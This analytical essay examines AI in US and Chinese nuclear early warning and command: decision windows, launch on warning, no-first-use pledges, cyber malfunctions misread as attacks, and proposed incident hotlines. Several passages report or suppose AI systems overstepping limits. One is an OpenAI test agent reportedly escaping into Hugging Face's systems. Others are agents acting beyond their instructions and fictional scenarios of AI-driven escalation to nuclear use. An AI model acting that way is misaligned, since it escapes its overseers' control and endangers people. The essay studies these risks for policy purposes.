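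AI can save at most the four minutes that assessment takes, since it can't slow the missile or help the radar detect it over the horizon. A radar 1,000 km closer to the attacker would detect the land-based missile about four minutes earlier, which is more than the AI in the table saves. The United States has this advantage because it operates radars in Alaska and Greenland, but China has no known radars on the polar route outside its territory.

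A few extra minutes can still help a great deal if people use them to get new information, as American officers did in November 1979 when they checked the satellites and radars directly. Three more minutes spent looking at the same AI-generated score would help much less.

### Where the saved minutes go

In the table's first case, AI gives a leader who already had 16 minutes another three, which is a modest benefit. The other two cases are more worrying. Without AI, the country can't fire before impact, so its leader has no reason to rush. With AI, it can fire in time, but only if the leader decides within one or two minutes. Although AI lengthens the decision window in these cases, the country was probably safer without one.

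Planners could gain far more time by not waiting for the radar. Acting on the satellite alone would give the leader 19 minutes instead of one, and a good AI filter would make this tempting because satellite alarms would be rarer and seem more trustworthy. But in the earlier illustrative calculation, a filtered satellite alarm was only about 1 per cent likely to be real, compared with 91 per cent once an independent radar had confirmed it. Skipping the radar would therefore remove the most valuable check in the system, and the 18 extra minutes would be worth having only if the leader spent them waiting for the radar.

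New weapons can also use up the time that AI saves. Qi (2021), in *‘Smart’ warfare and China–U.S. stability*, gives the example of hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than ten times the speed of sound and can maneuver to avoid detection. The main problem is their low altitude rather than their speed, since ordinary ballistic warheads are even faster. Radar picks up a glider later because it flies much lower. At an altitude of 50 km and ten times the speed of sound, it would come over the horizon about four minutes before impact, compared with ten for the ballistic missile. The six minutes lost are twice what AI saved in the table, although satellites could still detect the rocket that launched the glider.

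Commanders might also use the saved minutes themselves. They could set an earlier launch deadline so that their missiles were well clear of the silos before the first explosion, or they could prepare more options. A faster assessment gives the leader more time only if the launch plan reserves the saved minutes for the leader.

### The Chinese argument about speed

Ding and Jiang argue that commanders will rely on AI partly because the pace of war is increasing. As evidence, they say that a team from Carnegie Mellon University, working closely with the American military, used space assets, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. This figure appears in a passage about nuclear command, so readers could easily take it for a measurement of nuclear warning.

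Ding and Jiang cite an October 2020 article in Aviation Week. The magazine's online report, *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield*, describes Project Convergence, a six-week Army experiment in the Arizona desert that acted out phases of a land invasion. In one part, satellites found anti-aircraft missile launchers, and a ground station in Washington state sent the target data to Arizona, where it became a fire command for a long-range cannon.

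C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) defines the 20 minutes and 20 seconds as the time from collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to engage. That time depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays. The figure was a claim by Army officials, whose service was about to compete for money in a tight defense budget. According to Aviation Week, one attack missed after a communication link failed, and the general in charge called the target recognition software "brittle".

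Nobody in the experiment had to judge whether a nuclear attack was real. The cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds also doesn't fit the nuclear case, since a 20-minute assessment would last longer than the flight of a missile from a nearby submarine. If AI did speed up the assessment of a nuclear warning that much, the leader would have almost 20 more minutes to think, but Ding and Jiang use the figure to show the opposite.

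The experiment better supports a different argument, that if the United States could find and target China's mobile missile launchers this quickly, their crews would have less time to hide and China would have more reason to fire early. But hitting targets on the Army's own test range is much easier than finding launchers hidden deep inside China.

Qi's 2021 article makes a more careful argument about speed, focusing mainly on the course of a whole crisis, which could last days or weeks, rather than the half-hour after a launch. It argues that AI could needlessly speed up escalation from crisis to war, or from conventional to nuclear war. Better intelligence and surveillance could also leave less time for diplomatic mediation and crisis management. If one side can detect the other's force movements within minutes and respond at once, mediators may have no time to step in.

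This is plausible, but surveillance can also slow a crisis down. A government that can see its rival's missiles still in their garrisons has less reason to respond immediately. Qi acknowledges that AI can also be stabilizing by improving war games that show leaders where their actions could lead. Leaders would do this thinking in peacetime, when they have plenty of time.

Qi also offers an argument from game theory. Two rivals can cooperate without trusting each other if they expect to keep meeting, because each can punish the other later for cheating. In the standard model, cooperation can last if

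δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

where δ is the weight a player gives to the next round, T is the one-time gain from cheating, R is the payoff from continued cooperation, and P is the payoff once cooperation has collapsed. If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, cooperation needs δ to be at least 0.5. A secure second strike keeps δ high, because an attacker knows there will be another round. Qi fears that precise AI-enabled weapons will lower it by making a war look like something one side could finish in a single move.

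The argument is sound but incomplete, because speed alone can also help stability. If a country can detect and answer cheating sooner, the cheater benefits for less time, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. In Qi's model, the threat to stability comes from the ability to disarm an opponent. Slower computers would therefore do little to help if American weapons could still destroy China's missiles.

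Qi's 2026 essay lists compressed decision time first among the risks of military AI, but gives it only one clause. Qi writes more about the battlefield, where fast-moving systems could escape commanders' control or lead them into a bad decision, turning a chance incident into a conflict nobody can contain. On nuclear weapons, Qi worries that a country unsure whether its missiles would survive faces a "use it or lose it" choice. That pressure exists even if AI saves no time.

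By July 2026, the claim had become a starting point for discussion. The introduction to CISS's *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on the sidelines of the World Peace Forum, takes it as given that decision cycles "keep shortening" and turns to whether AI will strengthen stability or make miscalculation more likely. The introduction only sets up the conversation, so it isn't evidence that decision cycles are shortening. It also doesn't distinguish battlefield decisions from nuclear ones, and the best evidence of shortening comes from the battlefield.

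In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, a 2019 essay in the SIPRI collection that Saalman edited, Cai expects AI to harm strategic stability in most cases, but doesn't claim that speed will leave leaders less time to deliberate about nuclear use. Cai instead argues that AI could lead to escalation by blurring the line between conventional and nuclear war, making it easier to use force without risking soldiers' lives, and causing countries to misread each other's intentions.

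In the essay, Cai is fairly hopeful about early warning. Cai lists a possible lower risk of "accidental or misinformed launch" in a table, and thinks more accurate missile tracking could build trust, though a flawed or hacked system would make nuclear war much more likely. The table draws on presentations by Nishida Michiru and Petr Topychkanov and on discussion at the 2018 workshop in Beijing, so the entry on launch risk may not reflect a distinctively Chinese view.

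### The opposite claim in the same article

Ding and Jiang make the opposite argument when they discuss what China should do. They write that better warning and command systems would help lengthen the decision window (延长决策窗口期), so that leaders would make fewer hasty misjudgments.

The two claims look contradictory partly because "decision time" can mean the time someone needs to decide or the time someone has. Earlier in the article, Ding and Jiang count it among AI's benefits that it can cut the time for working through scenarios from days to seconds and greatly shorten decision time, by which they mean the time people need. If an officer needs three minutes less to assess a warning and the missile's arrival time stays the same, the leader has three more minutes to decide.

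Both claims can therefore be true, because a country's own AI can reduce the time it needs while its rival's AI and new weapons reduce the time it has. If better software saved China three minutes of assessment but a new US weapon arrived five minutes sooner, China's leader would have two minutes less to decide than before. Without the software, the leader would have five minutes less.

But Ding and Jiang apply this reasoning only to China. They think Pathfinder, an American system that uses AI to analyze data from the radars guarding North America's northern approaches, strengthens American defenses and makes an American first strike more tempting. By their argument about China, it should also give American leaders more time to decide and make them less likely to retaliate by mistake. That would benefit China, which could well be the target of a mistaken retaliation.

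They could reply that the United States, unlike China, has no policy against using nuclear weapons first, so better American systems could help it attack as well as defend. That is a fair reason to worry about AI that finds targets or helps plan strikes, but a much weaker reason to object to software that only helps officers decide whether a warning is real.

They also don't say what China's leaders should do with the extra time. In a footnote, they describe launch on warning as a high strategic risk because a technical fault or false alarm could trigger a mistaken launch. Yet a better warning system makes launching on warning possible. Their recommendation would make hasty decisions less likely if China used the minutes to check warnings and still waited for impact before retaliating, but it could make them more likely if China used better warning to launch before impact.

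The claim that AI could lengthen decision time has Western supporters too. Johnson's 2020 article *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* mostly warns about AI in strategic decisions, but it also says that AI "might expand the decision-making timeframe" for commanders in a crisis. Johnson thought that defense strategists around the world had overlooked this possibility. AI would gain commanders time by improving the flow of information and giving them a clearer picture of events, which is close to what Ding and Jiang expect for China.

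Johnson also points out that computers have been shortening the time for detection and decision since the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both automated parts of their nuclear warning and command systems. Long before machine learning, leaders had only minutes to decide. AI could make this problem better or worse, but removing AI would not give them much more time.

Johnson suggests in the article that the central risk of AI may be that it tempts leaders to act confidently when they should be cautious. If a model took only one minute to report a 98 per cent chance of attack, a leader would have more time to decide than before but might see less reason to use it.

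Messmer makes the clearest case that using AI in early warning could give leaders more time to make decisions and de-escalate, because AI can recognize patterns faster than people and analyze data more comprehensively. Messmer also warns that an AI system may be wrong and its operators may have too little time or information to challenge it. In 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down several friendly aircraft despite human supervision.

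Patriot crews had far less time than a nuclear leader would have, and they were using conventional weapons against nearby aircraft. But the case does show that the total number of minutes can be a misleading measure. An AI system that finishes its assessment three minutes early might still leave officers worse off if they would need ten minutes to find out why it was wrong.

By April 2025, Johnson was putting much more weight on the loss of time. In a policy note that month, Johnson argued that AI can speed up operations and leave people less time to deliberate in a crisis, and illustrated this with two fictional wars over Taiwan. Johnson wrote the note for an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government had launched.

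In one scenario, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. AI systems on both sides classify the other side's moves as hostile and recommend stronger responses, and the crisis becomes a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours. In the other scenario, the AI on an American ship misidentifies Chinese reconnaissance drones as an attack and strikes first. Chinese AI then recommends a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the human operators fully understand what is happening.

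The scenarios are useful for working out how a crisis could escalate, but they can't show how likely escalation is, because Johnson chose what the machines would do. The second assumes that governments would let a nuclear decision go ahead without full human understanding, which both China and the United States say they reject. Neither scenario involves a mistaken warning of incoming missiles. In the first, leaders have two days, which is enough time to talk by telephone if they are willing.

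These writings make a good case that AI could speed up a conventional war and leave less time for diplomacy before anyone considers nuclear weapons. The case that AI will shorten the few minutes for deciding after a nuclear warning is weak, because faster assessment leaves more time to decide unless something else uses it up. The greater danger is that a government will see the extra minutes as a reason to plan on firing before impact.

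### How posture sets the clock

If a country waits for impact, its leaders don't have to decide before the missile lands. They have as long as they, their communications and enough of their weapons survive, which could be hours or days. In that time they can look at where the explosions happened, work out who was responsible and decide how to respond. Saving three minutes on assessment therefore makes almost no difference to the decision to retaliate.

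At the other extreme, a country could automate its retaliation and leave its leader no time to decide. Johnson explains that this might look like a good way to deter an attack, because the attacker would know that retaliation was certain. But it would be hard to prove before a crisis that the system was automatic. Johnson compares it to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. The country would gain little deterrence and lose its ability to back down.

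Johnson predicted that countries with vulnerable second-strike forces, such as North Korea and perhaps China, would be more inclined to automate their nuclear forces and launch postures. China has since moved towards launching on warning, which fits part of the prediction, but there is no public evidence that it has automated the decision to launch.

For decades, Chinese leaders had plenty of time to decide, mainly because China, as Johnson noted in 2020, stored its warheads separately from its missiles. Crews would have had to bring them together before firing, so they could not launch within minutes, and nobody could press the leadership to order it.

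China's delay in retaliating once protected it from a hasty decision, but that is changing. Erickson (2025) calls the early warning counterstrike that China is developing "essentially launch-on-warning". Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's judgment that the missiles China has probably loaded into more than 100 silos are "very likely intended" to support this counterstrike. Korda's doubts about the number of loaded silos apply here too. If the Pentagon is right, China has given up the delay for those missiles.

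The pressure to decide quickly may be less than it seems. If 100 silos each hold a single-warhead missile, they contain only about a sixth of China's warheads. A leader who did not launch on a doubtful warning would risk that sixth, plus whatever else the same attack might destroy. Some of China's mobile missiles and submarines would probably survive, so China could keep the ability to fire the silo missiles early without ever needing to use it.

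But having the option to launch on warning also creates a risk. When a warning arrived, officers would have to tell the leader that the silo missiles might be lost within minutes, and the leader would have to decide whether to launch them first, a choice that a leader without the option would never face. The deterrent value that supporters see in the option has to outweigh the added chance of a mistaken launch, and that value is smaller if China's other forces already provide enough deterrence.

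### No first use as an answer to time pressure

In a 2026 essay, Qi suggests a no-first-use principle, or an initiative on mutual no first use, as further protection for stability. China already has a no-first-use pledge, but the United States has never adopted one. China's pledge does not specify how quickly it would retaliate. It therefore does not lengthen decision time, since a country with such a pledge can still plan to launch within minutes of a warning.

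A pledge can also help less directly, by making a warning harder to believe. Under the rule given earlier for acting on an alarm, leaders need stronger evidence when an attack is less likely to begin with. If an American pledge convinced Chinese leaders that a US first strike was ten times less likely, they would need evidence about ten times stronger before retaliating. They would have no more time to decide, but they would have a better reason to let the deadline pass. American leaders would benefit in the same way from China's pledge.

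Mutual no first use depends on each side believing the other's pledge, which is difficult because a pledge is easy to make and no inspector can verify it. Leaders would probably doubt the pledge most in a severe crisis, when it would be most useful. Qi doesn't explain how to make it credible. Changes that the other side could observe, such as in how many missiles each country keeps ready to fire, would help.

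A missile that China keeps ready to retaliate within minutes, as early warning counterstrike requires, is also ready to attack first within minutes, and a foreign satellite can't detect which China intends. As China deploys more of these missiles, its no-first-use pledge gives American officers less reason to dismiss a warning. They may then keep their own forces readier to fire, which would give Chinese leaders less reason to dismiss a warning too.

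A no-first-use pledge also wouldn't bar the United States from firing conventional missiles at Chinese silos. Qi warned in 2021 that AI could enable conventional weapons to destroy nuclear forces, including missiles in hardened silos, and that the country under attack might use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. Chinese officers couldn't tell from the radar track whether an incoming warhead was conventional or nuclear, and they would have just as little time to decide.

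China could deal with the problem more directly by promising to retaliate only after it had confirmed a nuclear explosion on its territory. Outsiders couldn't verify this promise either, but China would benefit from keeping it, because a false alarm could no longer lead it to start a nuclear war. However, China might lose its silo missiles in a real attack, so the promise would be credible only if Chinese leaders were confident that the rest of their force would survive.

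Early warning would still be useful under such a promise. If China received an alert, it could move its leaders to shelter, scatter its mobile launchers and call Washington. AI could speed up all of this, and China could reverse these steps if the warning turned out to be false. Moving the launchers would carry some risk, because American officers might think China was preparing to attack, but it would leave both sides time to find out what had happened.

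## A malfunction or intrusion mistaken for an attack

In October 2010, the US Air Force lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for most of an hour because a circuit card in an underground computer had come loose. The officers on duty couldn't have known this at first, since an intruder in the launch network might have produced similar symptoms.

In this kind of error, the fault is real, but people misjudge who or what caused it. According to the American and Chinese experts whose proposals Baptista and Chen reported in September 2026, an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The AI might have malfunctioned, gone beyond its instructions or fallen under someone else's control. The affected government would see the damage in its own network but couldn't tell whether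 anyone had ordered it.

### Why an accident can look deliberate

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS made the general argument in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, warning that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent". The Chinese edition has "hostile acts" (敌意行为) instead of "hostile intent". Xiao expects governments to find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque.

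Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a government could interpret an erroneous warning, a misclassification or an unplanned cyber action by a rival's AI as deliberate. It might have too little time and information to discover the mistake.

This is a prediction, and Xiao names no government that has made the mistake. The article does describe a relevant accident, in which an OpenAI agent being tested reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. An AI agent can therefore break into someone else's computers without an order from its developer. But the victim was a company, the incident ended in cooperation, and Xiao doesn't suggest that either government mistook it for an attack. Chinese officers who found an American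 agent in a military network would have much less reason to accept an innocent explanation.

Another of Xiao's examples shows that distrust can affect how people describe a flaw. China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and the word often implies that someone put it there on purpose.

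The most detailed work on misread incidents predates the current generation of AI. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a four-year project by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The team used public sources and consulted Chinese and American experts, including a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command and people connected with the PLA's National Defense University.

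Most of their scenarios begin with a real operation. One country might spy on the core of the other's nuclear command system, or on the power supplies and communications that support it. It might also attack a conventional military network without realising that the network carries nuclear orders. But in one scenario, people mistake a technical malfunction, an accident or a human error for a cyberattack, because they already suspect the other side and worry about their own networks. Such a malfunction, accident or error could also trigger a false warning of incoming missiles.

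Levite and colleagues expect a malfunction or intrusion to become more likely to be mistaken for an attack as armed forces add AI to nuclear command systems. They note that new technology can make these systems harder to understand, even for their operators. An operator who doesn't know how a system normally behaves will struggle to recognise an ordinary fault.

Even finding a real intruder wouldn't show whether they had come to spy or to sabotage, because both require much the same access. As one veteran cyber operator told the project, "when you are in, you are in". The intruder could also be from a third country. Before the 2018 Winter Olympics, attackers planted clues in their malware that pointed to North Korea, and investigators only later traced it to Russians. Even long investigations rarely answer every question about who was responsible and what they wanted.

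A group of specialists found these scenarios plausible, but that is poor evidence of how often such mistakes would happen. Better detection can't solve one problem in the scenarios, because even a perfect record of what an intruder did may not show what the intruder planned to do next.

Officers' suspicions will also depend on what they think their rival wants to do. In a May 2026 essay, Jiang explains that Chinese strategists have long worried about "left-of-launch" operations, American efforts to disable an enemy's missiles before they can be fired, partly by cyber means. If a Chinese missile fails a routine check during a crisis, its crew therefore has reason to suspect American sabotage. The United States might want China to believe it has this capability, because that could deter an attack, but the belief also makes every unexplained Chinese malfunction more dangerous.

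China has also accused the US National Security Agency of attacks on its National Time Service Center dating back to 2022. Military communications and navigation depend on accurate time. After such an accusation, officials might suspect sabotage if a worn-out part made the time signal drift.

### Jiang's sequence of automated responses

Jiang describes how automated defences could turn a minor incident into a conflict. One country's defensive AI detects suspicious activity and responds without waiting for a person. The other country interprets the response as an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. Jiang fears that such exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene.

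This sequence can happen only if the defensive AI acts outside its own network. Blocking traffic or isolating an infected computer gives the other government little to misinterpret. But if the AI disables a foreign computer that seems to be the source of the intrusion, that computer's owner sees what looks like an unprovoked attack. The owner may be innocent, since intruders often work through other people's machines.

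American cyber strategy makes such a response conceivable. Under a policy known as defending forward, the Pentagon aims to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", as Levite and colleagues quote it. American officials told them the policy's purpose remained defensive, while Chinese experts thought it made a crisis more likely. The policy doesn't require automation, but Jiang's sequence depends on a government letting AI carry it out without human approval.

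If a malfunction or intrusion were mistaken for an attack and both sides' systems responded automatically, people could fall behind very quickly. Suppose each response takes one minute and officials need half an hour to reach the other government by telephone. The two systems could exchange 30 responses before anyone spoke, and each response would look like evidence that the previous one had been part of a planned attack.

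Jiang's sequence describes a cyber conflict, and the Carnegie project adds a step that could turn it into a nuclear crisis. China may already use a single command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles, and American officials have said their planned network linking all the services will be "intertwined" with nuclear command. An automated response against a conventional headquarters could therefore cut links that also carry nuclear orders. Chinese leaders would see only that they were losing contact with their nuclear forces during a crisis.

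The obvious place to interrupt the sequence is the first response. A government could let AI act freely inside its own networks but require a person's approval before it acted in anyone else's. This would slow some legitimate defence, though blocking and isolating would still happen at machine speed. Either government could adopt this rule without the other's agreement, and would benefit even if the other did not adopt it.

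### Whether the victim has only minutes

Unlike a missile's flight time, a network fault doesn't by itself set a deadline. Leaders who lose contact with some of their missiles can spend hours looking for the cause unless they fear they will soon lose the ability to retaliate. They might fear this if the failure were spreading or had disabled the sensors that detect incoming missiles.

Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology argued in 2021 that AI-enabled cyberattacks, because they are fast and hard to attribute, would raise the pressure to use nuclear weapons, most of all under launch on warning. This makes sense because a country that plans to fire before impact needs its sensors and communications to keep working for perhaps half an hour. Losing them for 20 minutes could make it miss the chance to fire, while a country that waits for impact could use that time for repairs.

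The argument therefore applies more strongly to China as it develops an early warning counterstrike. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see no first use as a way to simplify nuclear command and relieve time pressure. As with missile warnings, a no-first-use policy helps only if the country also waits for impact before retaliating.

Fear of cyberattack can lead a government to shorten its own decision time. Levite and colleagues worry that it might adopt launch on warning, or authorise local commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Giving commanders that authority would be particularly dangerous in a case like the one in Wyoming, because a loose part could cut off contact and leave crews authorised to launch.

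They prefer backup communications, command posts and power supplies. Backups give leaders more time and help them tell an accident from an attack. Suppose a country has three independent links to its missiles, each of which is down 1 per cent of the time for ordinary reasons. It will find a given link down fairly often and can treat this as routine. All three will be down by chance only about one-millionth of the time, so losing them together is strong evidence that something has gone badly wrong.

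If the same AI managed all three links, losing them all at once would be much weaker evidence of an attack, as with sensors that share software. Officers who didn't know the links shared an AI might conclude that only an enemy could have cut them all at once.

American declaratory policy makes a mistake more dangerous. The United States has said it would consider any means at its disposal in response to cyber aggression, a policy that Levite and colleagues think could conceivably justify a nuclear response to an attack on its command system. The threat may deter some attacks, but if the United States misidentified the source of an intrusion, it could retaliate with nuclear weapons against a country that had done nothing.

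### Promises to leave nuclear command alone

Officers would have fewer incidents to misread if nobody intruded into nuclear command systems. Levite and colleagues considered several forms that a commitment not to intrude could take. The two governments could agree on a general description of the core systems, covering command posts, early warning, weapons and the links between them. Alternatively, each could give the other a list of what it wanted left alone. They could also agree to define nothing in advance. A country that found an intruder would then notify the suspected government and expect it to withdraw or explain itself.

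The Chinese participants generally welcomed these ideas. They saw the United States as more capable in cyberspace and thought restraint would reduce pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and raise its alert levels. The American participants mostly thought the ideas were unwise or impractical. They expected China to start any conflict, so they didn't want to give up a means of limiting Chinese escalation. They also doubted that China would keep such a promise, and neither side could verify it.

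As an alternative, the Americans suggested that each country study the unintended effects of its own cyber operations and rehearse them in exercises. The project also considered a rule that only the authority that can order nuclear use may order an attack, including a cyberattack, on nuclear command systems.

The proposals of 2026 still reflect this disagreement. In May, Jiang proposed that the two governments explore commitments not to attack each other's AI systems within nuclear command at all, whether by hacking or data poisoning. In September, Melanie Sisson made a narrower proposal in a Brookings article to which Jiang also contributed. Sisson argued that only humans should have authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Baptista and Chen write that this would restrict who can start such an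 attack but would still let a president order one.

Jiang's September proposal comes much closer to Sisson's. It includes protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a red line against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, which Sisson would also forbid. Agreement on that red line seems the most achievable, because neither government would have to give up an option that its leaders might want to use.

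Such a rule would make unordered attacks rarer, but it couldn't prevent every malfunction. A country that believed its rival followed the rule would also be more likely to conclude that a person had ordered any attack that did occur. Levite and colleagues discuss holding senior leaders accountable for whatever their cyber operators do, even without authorisation. That would give leaders a good reason to supervise their operators, but it would also make admitting an accident riskier for them.

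An AI agent can avoid nuclear command systems only if its developers can tell it which computers those are, which is among the information governments most want to hide. Jiang recognises that civilian and dual-use equipment may be spread throughout the network and wants the two sides to discuss how to distinguish it. A detailed list would help them avoid accidents, but each side could also use it to choose targets.

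In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao wants China and the United States to recognise each other's security red lines, and welcomes Sisson's suggestion to begin with a hierarchy of risks. Ranking risks is easier than listing computers and reveals much less. It could also direct attention to systems where an accident would be most dangerous, such as networks shared by conventional and nuclear forces.

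Experts have made such recommendations for some time. Jiang notes that the Track II dialogue behind the 2021 report called for attention to these risks, but that the two governments never included its points in an agreed policy.

### A channel that only checks the facts

Accidents would still happen, so several Chinese experts want a way to ask about them. Qi makes the most carefully limited proposal, a channel that would establish only whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". Qi suggests a minimal template so that officials could exchange the essential facts quickly.

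| Item in Qi's template | What the other side could learn | How far it could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | Whether the anomaly matches events in its own records | Well, if it keeps good records |
| Affected sector | Whether the problem is near nuclear systems | Only for its own networks |
| Confidence in attribution | How sure the sender is about who did it | Hardly at all |
| Signs of disguise | Whether a third party may be responsible | Partly, with technical details |
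| Steps taken to contain it | Whether the sender is trying to stop it | Well, if the intrusion stops |

The template conflicts somewhat with Qi's wish to leave blame aside, because a government that states its confidence in attribution is already commenting on blame. It would also require a victim whose nuclear communications were failing to admit that weakness to the rival most able to exploit it. A government whose own AI had malfunctioned would have a stronger reason to fill in the form.

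The last item is probably the most valuable, because an attacker can't easily fake it. Suppose that during a crisis a country thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack, and the other government denies responsibility. If 95 per cent of innocent governments and 90 per cent of guilty ones would do the same, the denial lowers the chance of a deliberate attack only from 50 to about 49 per cent.

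Suppose the other government says its AI has gone wrong and promises to stop it. Assume, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of governments with a runaway system could stop it in time, while only 5 per cent of deliberate attackers would call off their attack to appear innocent. If the intrusion stops, the chance that it was deliberate falls to about 8 per cent. If it continues, the chance rises to about 70 per cent, so a government that reported an accident and then failed to contain it could look guiltier than before. The ability to shut down an AI system quickly therefore matters at least as much as the telephone line.

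The example also treats all deliberate intrusions alike. A country caught spying might withdraw and use the channel to falsely blame a faulty AI agent. If the victim accepted the excuse, the crisis could still end.

Jiang proposes a more ambitious measure, a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell another that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The third message is particularly useful because officials could truthfully send it within minutes, before they knew what had happened. An AI incident could well affect the network that officials needed to discuss it. In May, Jiang also mentioned CATALINK, a design for a hardened emergency link, for cases in which an attack or AI interference had disabled ordinary communications.

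Xiao would start with designated contact points in the relevant agencies, which might later develop into a fuller crisis mechanism. This responds to what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". People who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies, universities and specialist groups, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. A general who answered a hotline might not know whether a developer's account of a malfunction was plausible.

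### Will anyone answer?

Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies doubts the value of the existing US-China military crisis line. According to Baptista and Chen, she pointed to February 2023, when Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon. In a January 2026 article for War on the Rocks, she argued that China's rigid hierarchy prevents junior officers from taking the initiative with Americans, and that nobody wants to talk until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days or longer.

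This is a serious objection to any channel meant to work within minutes. Qi and Xiao don't answer it in their 2026 essays, nor does Jiang in the May essay. All three propose new arrangements without explaining why Chinese officials would respond faster than they have before.

The balloon case may overstate the problem, however. China's defence ministry said that the American decision to shoot the balloon down had not created the right atmosphere for a call. If that was the reason, the refusal was at least partly political. China would have a much stronger motive to call if its own AI had entered an American nuclear network and Beijing wanted to avoid retaliation. The Americans would then have to decide whether to believe what China told them.

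Freeman's point about hierarchy is harder to dismiss, since a Chinese officer might need permission to place a call as well as to answer one. Qi's narrow template might get around this, because leaders could approve in peacetime exactly which facts a duty officer may send, without authorising the officer to negotiate, apologise or accept blame. Regular drills would show whether this worked. If Chinese officers couldn't return a completed form within, say, 15 minutes during an exercise, American officers shouldn't count on receiving one in a crisis.

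Levite and colleagues also list a coordination mechanism between the two countries' computer emergency response teams, which handle major cyber incidents. Engineers could exchange details of faulty code with less political embarrassment than generals, although nuclear networks would probably be too secret to discuss in full.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The leaders decided in May 2026 to start an AI dialogue. The only previous official round had taken place in May 2024. Also in May 2026, CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argued that the leaders could agree on military AI measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on innovation. Chinese and American teams then discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

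After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the key sentences from each announcement. The White House, which now calls AI "super intelligence", announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council used almost the same words but referred to "AI incidents" and promised the exchange in November.

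The commitment is very general. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Qi's template would specify what each side has to tell the other, but the announcements don't mention it or anything like it.

The November round appears to have gone ahead. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was reporting a public statement by an American official that would be easy to contradict. However, "launched" is vague, and the statement does not indicate what the two sides discussed.

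It is also unclear whether the new arrangements cover nuclear systems. The September sentences don't mention nuclear weapons or military AI. "AI incidents" is broad enough to include an AI agent that interferes with a nuclear command link, but it could equally cover only commercial models and civilian infrastructure. The 2024 Biden–Xi understanding doesn't fill the gap, because it has no procedure for reporting an accident.

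The choice of officials gives some reason to doubt that nuclear incidents are a priority. Bessent, whose department handles finance, focused on creating the channel in the talks before the summit. China's Foreign Ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons, but Baptista and Chen found no single equivalent in Washington. A Treasury official could pass on a message about a runaway AI agent, but officers watching a nuclear network fail would need to receive a message within minutes. The two governments would have to connect the channel to their military command centers to make that possible, and neither has announced that it will.

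## How the Chinese and Western arguments differ

Chinese and American experts mostly name the same dangers in AI-assisted nuclear warning, but their footnotes suggest that they didn't draw up their lists independently. The overlap is therefore probably weaker evidence that the dangers are real than it would be if they had, because independent groups seldom make the same mistakes.

### What the Chinese authors read

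Ding and Jiang's 2025 article is one of three Chinese texts whose notes are worth counting. Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua's CISS wrote or co-wrote the other two. *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (Zhu, 2021) is written for policymakers and discusses the risks of military AI and what China and the United States could do about them. *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reviews the scholarly debate on AI and international security.

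| Text | Notes or references | Citing Western work |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and Jiang, whole article | 66 | About half |
| Ding and Jiang, on AI in American nuclear forces | 12 | 12 |
| Ding and Jiang, on why commanders would defer to AI | 4 | 4 |
| Zhu | 33 | 29 |
| Zhu and colleagues, first 26 references | 26 | 18 |

These counts are rough. One note can list several works, and some of the Western works are classics of deterrence theory that scholars in any country would cite.

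The Chinese arguments draw most heavily on Western material for facts about American forces and about how people treat machines. Ding and Jiang take most of what they report about AI in American nuclear forces from news agencies, newspapers and defence magazines. As signs that AI is spreading into the American arsenal, they list better memory and data storage for the system that carries orders to nuclear units, and a new component that helps warheads detonate at the right moment, but neither upgrade, as they describe it, involves AI. Their four claims about the machines' own weaknesses have no notes, so their sources can't be traced, but all four had appeared in Western writing years earlier.

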